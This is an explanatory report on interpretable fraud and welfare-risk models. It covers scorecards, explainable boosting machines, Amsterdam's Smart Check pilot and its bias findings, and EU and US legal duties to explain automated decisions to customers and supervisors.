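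A scorecard gives points for each signal and raises an alert when the total reaches a set threshold. Suppose a new recipient is worth 4 points, a new device 2, a large amount 3 and a long-standing account −1, and the bank reviews payments with 7 points or more. The £4,800 payment has all four signals, so it scores 8. If the analyst finds that the device is not new, she can subtract its 2 points and see that the payment would not have raised an alert. Subtracting a signal's Shapley value in the same way can give the wrong answer. The bank can also calculate what share of past payments with 8 points were fraudulent and show that share as the confidence score.

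A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. The curve for the amount might rise steeply up to £1,000 and then flatten. In the version with pairwise terms, the formula is

log-odds of fraud = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting value, *x*ᵢ is the value of signal *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the curve that converts this value into a contribution. The last sum covers selected pairs of signals, each with its own table or heat map. An explainable boosting machine is a model of this type. It builds many small decision trees, each using only one signal or one selected pair, then adds up the trees for each signal to make a single curve, so an analyst can look up every contribution on a graph.

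A pairwise term solves the display problem in the two-signal payment example, where a new payee and a large amount raise the score mainly when they occur together.

| Line in the explanation | Log-odds | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual payment to a known payee | −2.94 | 0.05 |
| New payee | +0.75 | 0.10 |
| Large amount | +1.21 | 0.27 |
| New payee and large amount together | +3.18 | 0.90 |

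Without the last line, the score would be 0.27, far below the 0.80 threshold, so the analyst can see that the alert depended on the combination. The Shapley breakdown of the same alert divides the 3.18 equally between the two signals.

The model can show a combination only if its developers allowed a term for it. Suppose fraud occurs at exactly the rates in this example, and the bank fits a model without the pairwise term to the 100 past payments used earlier. The best fit still scores the alert at 0.82, but the score for a large payment to a known payee is 0.49 instead of 0.15. The explanation would still be faithful to the model, but the model would be less accurate.

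Additive models also need a baseline. The table starts from a usual payment to a known payee, while the software for these models commonly centres each curve on the average training case. The choice of baseline changes the individual lines of the table but not their total, so the display has to show which baseline was used.

### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* compares models on 118,108 online payments, 4,133 of them fraudulent. Logistic regression, the simplest of these models, is an additive model with straight lines instead of curves and no pairwise terms. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and the share of frauds caught.

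| Model | Ranking quality (AUC) | Frauds caught | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 3.4% |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 33.8% | 55.7% | 1.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 39.5% | 60.9% | 0.9% |
| Graph neural network | 0.92 | 52.4% | 70.6% | 0.8% |

Logistic regression ranks frauds above genuine payments almost as well as XGBoost, but the difference is much larger in the alerts that analysts review. Logistic regression found about 1,470 frauds and flagged 3,900 genuine payments, while XGBoost found 1,630 and flagged 1,050. A bank that switched from XGBoost to logistic regression for readability would give its analysts nearly four times as many false alerts.

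The comparison uses only one dataset and is unfair to both sides. Each model uses the threshold that best balances its own precision and detection, so the false-positive rates differ. At XGBoost's rate of 0.9%, logistic regression would have caught even fewer frauds than the table shows. On the other hand, the comparison includes no scorecard or explainable boosting machine, and the dataset has 433 variables, so the logistic regression may not have been very readable.

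At OCBC and in the money-laundering triage experiment, trained models were also more precise than the particular fixed rules they were tested against. These comparisons don't test Rudin's claim, which is about readable models trained with serious effort. A bank could test it by training an explainable boosting machine and an ensemble on the same payments, setting both thresholds to produce the number of alerts its analysts can review, and comparing the value of the frauds each one catches.

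### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put a readable model into live use in 2023 to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque alternatives, after biased algorithms had caused several scandals in the Netherlands.

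Most of what is known about the results comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical one is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality, age and obvious stand-ins such as postcodes.

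According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model labelled some applications "investigation-worthy", and an employee of the enforcement department checked whether each one really was. If so, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, made the decision. The entry says that the algorithm made clear which data led to the label, but doesn't describe how staff saw those data or whether they saw how much each contributed. Staff had training and written instructions on the danger of trusting the model too much.

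Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
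| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It then reweighted the past applications and retrained the model. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. This removed most of the gap, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

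The improvements did not last in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more applications than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown a bias in the same direction before the pilot.

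Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If those two figures were the true rates, correcting for the rebalanced training data would turn a score of 0.56 into roughly 0.09. This calculation is rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it shows how a readable score can be badly calibrated. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which nobody has explained.

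The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The investigators' performance results are more detailed, but they relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The platform's description of the bias analysis as inconclusive is easier to defend than its claim about performance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged about a tenth of them, a difference of 22% would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

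Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias the project had helped to measure.

Readability helped here. A council of welfare recipients and their representatives could see the proposed variables and object to them, and the city then removed age and several others. Journalists could enter an invented applicant and see how the model scored each feature. But the city found the bias by comparing errors between groups, not by reading the model, and that test works equally well on a model nobody can read. Using the same kind of test, Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, which the city had not checked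 for, and that the reweighting had made this worse.

### What reading the model leaves unsolved

In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, a Dutch law article, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) compare Smart Check with a welfare model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021. They call both models black boxes, Rotterdam's more so. They apply the term to Smart Check because complex statistics determine how many points it gives each feature. That is too strong as a description of what the model does, since anyone with the curves can read exactly how much each value adds. But they are right that the curves don't justify the points, so an applicant can learn that her number of addresses raised her score without learning why it should. They also ask why Amsterdam apparently never considered simpler explicit rules.

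A readable formula can still have opaque inputs. One of the features available in Rotterdam was a civil servant's judgement of how assertive the person was. The line "Assertiveness +0.2" would faithfully show its effect on the score, but the judgement itself might be impossible to check. In fraud detection, a scorecard might include a risk rating bought from another company that calculates it with an unreadable model.

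Proxies are hard to find by reading the model because a curve doesn't show who is at each point on it. The curve for the number of addresses looks the same whether or not migrants have more addresses on file. Meuwese and colleagues note that every possible feature correlates to some degree with a protected characteristic, so removing the suspicious ones can't eliminate proxies. Correlated features also make the curves less certain, because training can assign the points to either of two signals that always appear together. The explanation is then true only of the version of the model the bank happened to get.

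A model can also be too large to read. Rotterdam's model added up 500 small decision trees. In an example from *rotterdam risk scores*, one tree uses a person's age when their child was born, the time at their address and notes from their appointments, and then contributes 0.0066 to the total. That tree is easy to follow, but nobody can keep 500 of them in mind. Additive models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Smart Check's 15 features allow 105 pairs, while the 280 features in OCBC's mule detector would allow 39,060. Developers therefore have to limit the number of terms, and each combination they leave out may reduce accuracy.

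A readable model also reproduces the labels it learned from. Amsterdam acknowledged that its staff had used their own interpretation in deciding which past applications were "investigation-worthy". If caseworkers had been more suspicious of people who had applied before, the model would have learned to add points for an earlier application. The explanation would accurately show those points, and a reviewer could easily mistake the caseworkers' old suspicion for evidence about the applicant.

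Finally, a rule can be bad even when everyone understands it. Amsterdam and Leiden once used the Fraud Scorecard, a system introduced more than 20 years ago that treated gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors. A caseworker could have explained an applicant's score to her accurately and completely, including the part that came from being a woman. The explanation would have given her a reason to object, but the score would still have been unfair.

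## What must be explained by law, and to whom?

An applicant can object to a bad rule only if someone has to tell her about it. European Union law gives flagged people several rights to an explanation, but these cover different decisions, and some do not apply yet. Other rules cover what a bank should be able to show its supervisors. The main rights and rules in October 2026 were as follows.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Does it apply now? | What it requires |
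|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | Yes | The procedure actually applied, in a form the person can understand |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | Unclear | A clear and meaningful account of the system's role and of the decision |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | A bank's customer | From 10 July 2027 | An explanation of the decision, except about a suspicion report |
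| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 77 | Supervisors and investigators | From 10 July 2027 | A record of how the bank assessed the suspicion |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | The bank's own experts and its supervisors | Yes, but it is not binding | No explanation of individual alerts |

### The procedure "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025).

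A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts, so the explanation was apparently unfaithful, though simple and plausible.

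The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real one.

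The GDPR therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, and these aims can conflict. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the range of data assigned each value. The expert also wanted her to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check her own. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

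That would be a counterfactual explanation, which Dun & Bradstreet could test by changing the data and running its model again. The judgment doesn't settle whether a breakdown of how much each signal contributed would also be enough. One alert can have several correct breakdowns, depending on the baseline it is compared with, so a customer who wasn't told the baseline could easily misunderstand the breakdown.

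CK also has limited means of checking what she is told. She can check her personal data, which another part of Article 15 lets her access, but the judgment does not entitle her to the expert's list of scores. If an organisation believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. In these disputes, the authority or court may be the only outsider able to compare the explanation with the calculation.

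The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions cover decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Many alerts fall outside these provisions because a person makes the final decision. If a bank's software froze a customer's account without any review, she would have a strong claim to an explanation. Her claim would be weaker if an analyst had investigated the alert first.

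The boundary between automated and human decisions is not always obvious. The Court took a broad view of automated decisions in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. A credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. A supplier's fraud score that leads a bank to close accounts looks similar. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to analysts who nearly always follow their own bank's score. But if a bank planted false alerts and its analysts accepted most of them, the bank would have trouble arguing that the analysts were really making the decisions.

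Authorities have enforced the right. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a €492,000 fine for a company whose algorithms had rejected people without human oversight. The company didn't sufficiently explain the reasons when those people asked for them.

The judgment does not bind courts in the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR. The United States has no general federal right of this kind, although lenders there must give reasons for refusing credit. Other people may have to sue to find out what led to an alert, as the students in the Kenwood lawsuit did.

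### The AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap left by the GDPR because it also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people significantly affected by such a decision ask how it was made, and the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Recital 171, in the Act's introduction, refers to decisions based "mainly" on such a system.

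Payment-fraud detection is largely exempt. As adopted in 2024, Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. If the £4,800 payment had gone through a bank in the EU, Article 86 would therefore give the customer no right to know why the bank stopped it. Annex III does include many uses of facial recognition and systems for deciding on public benefits, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other laws make exceptions to it or where EU law already provides the same right.

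The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the independent information page *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the duties for Annex III systems were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

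Article 86 was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the duties for high-risk systems, so a delay to those duties would not necessarily delay the right to an explanation. That depends on the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates. Readers can check both this date and the current wording of the fraud exception in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the Act.

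Article 86 may require less detail about the model than the GDPR does. Suppose a city tells a welfare applicant that its software selected her application, an employee agreed that it needed investigation, and the investigator found an undeclared bank account. This explanation arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, without explaining why the model selected her. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that people must learn enough to challenge the decision effectively. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which supports this reading. Even this minimal explanation would have helped someone in Jalil Richardson's position by revealing the software match.

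### What a bank may not tell its customer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets new rules against money laundering, which apply from 10 July 2027. Under these rules, the European Union will let banks make decisions about customers with automated or AI systems if they meet three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its required checks on customers.
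- A person is meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, to refuse an occasional transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks the customer.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

The explanation must cover a decision that a person helped make, so a faithful one must include that person's reasons as well as any influence from the model. Explaining such a decision may be no easier than explaining a score, since the security analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often made the right decision without explaining it correctly. Article 76 doesn't define what an explanation must contain and has no explicit test of faithfulness or clarity.

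A ban on disclosure in Article 73 accompanies the exception for suspicion reports. A bank may not tell the customer that it has sent or will send a report, or that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's activity for a possible report. The ban therefore also covers assessments that ended without a report. A customer who knew about the suspicion could move the money or destroy evidence. National laws based on a 2015 EU directive already contain a similar ban, as do US and UK laws.

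Suppose the furniture importer has an account in the EU in 2028, and its bank suspects the foreign transfer. The bank must hold the transfer until it has reported the suspicion and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it receives no instruction to the contrary within three working days of the report, it may make the transfer after assessing the risks. Meanwhile the importer sees that the payment is late, but the bank can't tell it why.

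If the bank later closes the account, the importer can ask for an explanation of the closure but not of the report. If the suspicious payments were the only reason for the closure, a complete and faithful explanation would reveal the suspicion. The bank could decline to explain, or give a partial reason if one exists, such as the importer's failure to provide invoices. Inventing a harmless reason would be unfaithful and hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement to explain what the organisation actually did.

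The GDPR allows laws to restrict people's rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of those rights. Such a law should normally let people know that the restriction applies to them, unless this would defeat its purpose. Money-laundering checks are a clear case for withholding even this information, because the reply "the law prevents us from answering" could be enough to warn a launderer.

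### Could the reasons help offenders?

Banks worry that explaining a fraud alert will teach thieves to stay under the limits, even when the bank hasn't filed a report. The danger depends on which signal the explanation reveals, since a thief can change the amount of a payment in seconds but can't quickly change an account's age. It also depends on the number of explanations, because someone who controls many accounts could collect the reasons for each refusal and gradually work out the limits. Evidence from real frauds is hard to find, so it is difficult to say how much these worries justify withholding explanations.

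An honest customer usually needs less detail than a thief would want. She has to know that the recipient's newness mattered before she can point out that the "new" recipient is an old one with a new account number, but she doesn't need to know the exact limit on the amount. In the two-signal model, the bank could tell her that a payment of her usual size, or one to someone she had paid before, would have gone through. This explanation is faithful and easy to understand, and it doesn't reveal the exact limit.

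It is uncertain whether a court would consider such an answer precise enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, describes the duty as explaining which data the organisation used and how. A bank that regards its exact limits as trade secrets would have to show them to the authority or court, and could not withhold the explanation entirely.

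Explanations can also leak information about the training data. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use SHAP breakdowns to work out which payments a fraud model had learned from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 61.7% of the time for a model that was trained on all the data in one place and deliberately tuned to overfit, so that it partly memorised its training cases.

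They also simulated three banks that trained models separately and combined them without sharing payment data. The attacker's accuracy was only 51.6%, and adding random noise to the breakdowns reduced it to 49.8%. With 1,200 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so this single run gives no good evidence that the noise made the combined model safer.

The noise affected only the explanations, so fraud detection was unchanged, but the explanations became less faithful. Eight of the original top ten signals remained in the top ten, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.79. Explanations of individual payments may have suffered much more. The method limits the overall size of each breakdown so that, with 40 signals, the average share can't exceed about 0.13. The formula in the paper implies noise averaging about 0.67 per signal, five times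 as much. If so, the rankings must agree this well because they combine many payments, and an analyst reading one noisy breakdown would learn almost nothing.

This defence also does little to prevent evasion. Gul and Homayounvala present the eight surviving signals as useful to auditors, but the same signals would be equally useful to a thief trying to learn what the model relies on.

### What reviewers are entitled to

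Since February 2025, the AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to promote the "AI literacy" of the staff who work with it. The duty covers banks' fraud analysts because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The organisation must consider its staff's knowledge and the people on whom it uses the system. Under the wording the EU introduced in July 2026, it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A bank could probably comply by running a course on signal breakdowns, without checking whether its analysts can recognise a misleading breakdown.

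The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems go further, and those for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. Suppliers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output correctly, and the people overseeing them must be able to guard against automation bias. If a system uses facial recognition to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police. The requirement for correct interpretation suggests that an explanation supplied for this purpose should be faithful, but the Act doesn't prescribe a measure of faithfulness such as comprehensiveness or infidelity. Fraud detectors covered by the exception will not have to meet these duties.

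### What supervisors and auditors can ask for

American bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. If an American bank copied OCBC's system for finding money mules, the guidance would cover the decision trees that score the customers but not the language model that writes the narratives. The bank would have to decide for itself which controls were suitable for the narratives.

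The guidance creates no duty to explain alerts, even for the models it covers. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one way for experts to check whether a model's design is sound. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

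The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, which tests the alerts but not their explanations. A bank that buys software from a supplier may not receive the code, as the guidance recognises, but it can still test the explanations by sending the software altered cases.

The same OCC bulletin withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July 2026, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, from the consulting firm CRA, still described this request as planned.

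International and European supervisors have paid more attention to explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, discusses the weaknesses of methods such as SHAP and LIME. It suggests that supervisors could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. In its 2025 guide to internal models, the European Central Bank expects banks to be able to explain their machine-learning models and justify their complexity, but the guide covers models for calculating capital requirements, not systems that raise alerts.

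The Omnibus now allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, subject to safeguards. This can include data processed for systems that aren't high-risk. A bank could therefore compare false-alert rates between groups, the kind of test that revealed the bias in Amsterdam.

From July 2027, the anti-money-laundering regulation will also require banks to keep a record of each assessment of suspicious activity. The record must include the information the bank considered and the result, even if the bank decided not to file a report. Banks will have to keep it unredacted for five years after the customer relationship ends, and authorities can extend that period by up to five years. If an analyst relied on a signal breakdown or a written account, it should probably be in the record as part of the information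 considered.

Such a record shows which explanation the analyst saw, but not whether it was faithful. To test that years later, an auditor would need the exact inputs, the model version, the threshold and the baseline. Article 77 doesn't specifically require banks to keep any of these. The bank may also have shared the explanation by then, because the regulation lets banks exchange information about suspicious customers in certain partnerships. They may share results produced by AI only if people have adequately overseen the process, and the receiving bank must assess the information before acting on it. The receiving bank can compare the explanation with its own records of the customer, but it can't rerun the other bank's model.
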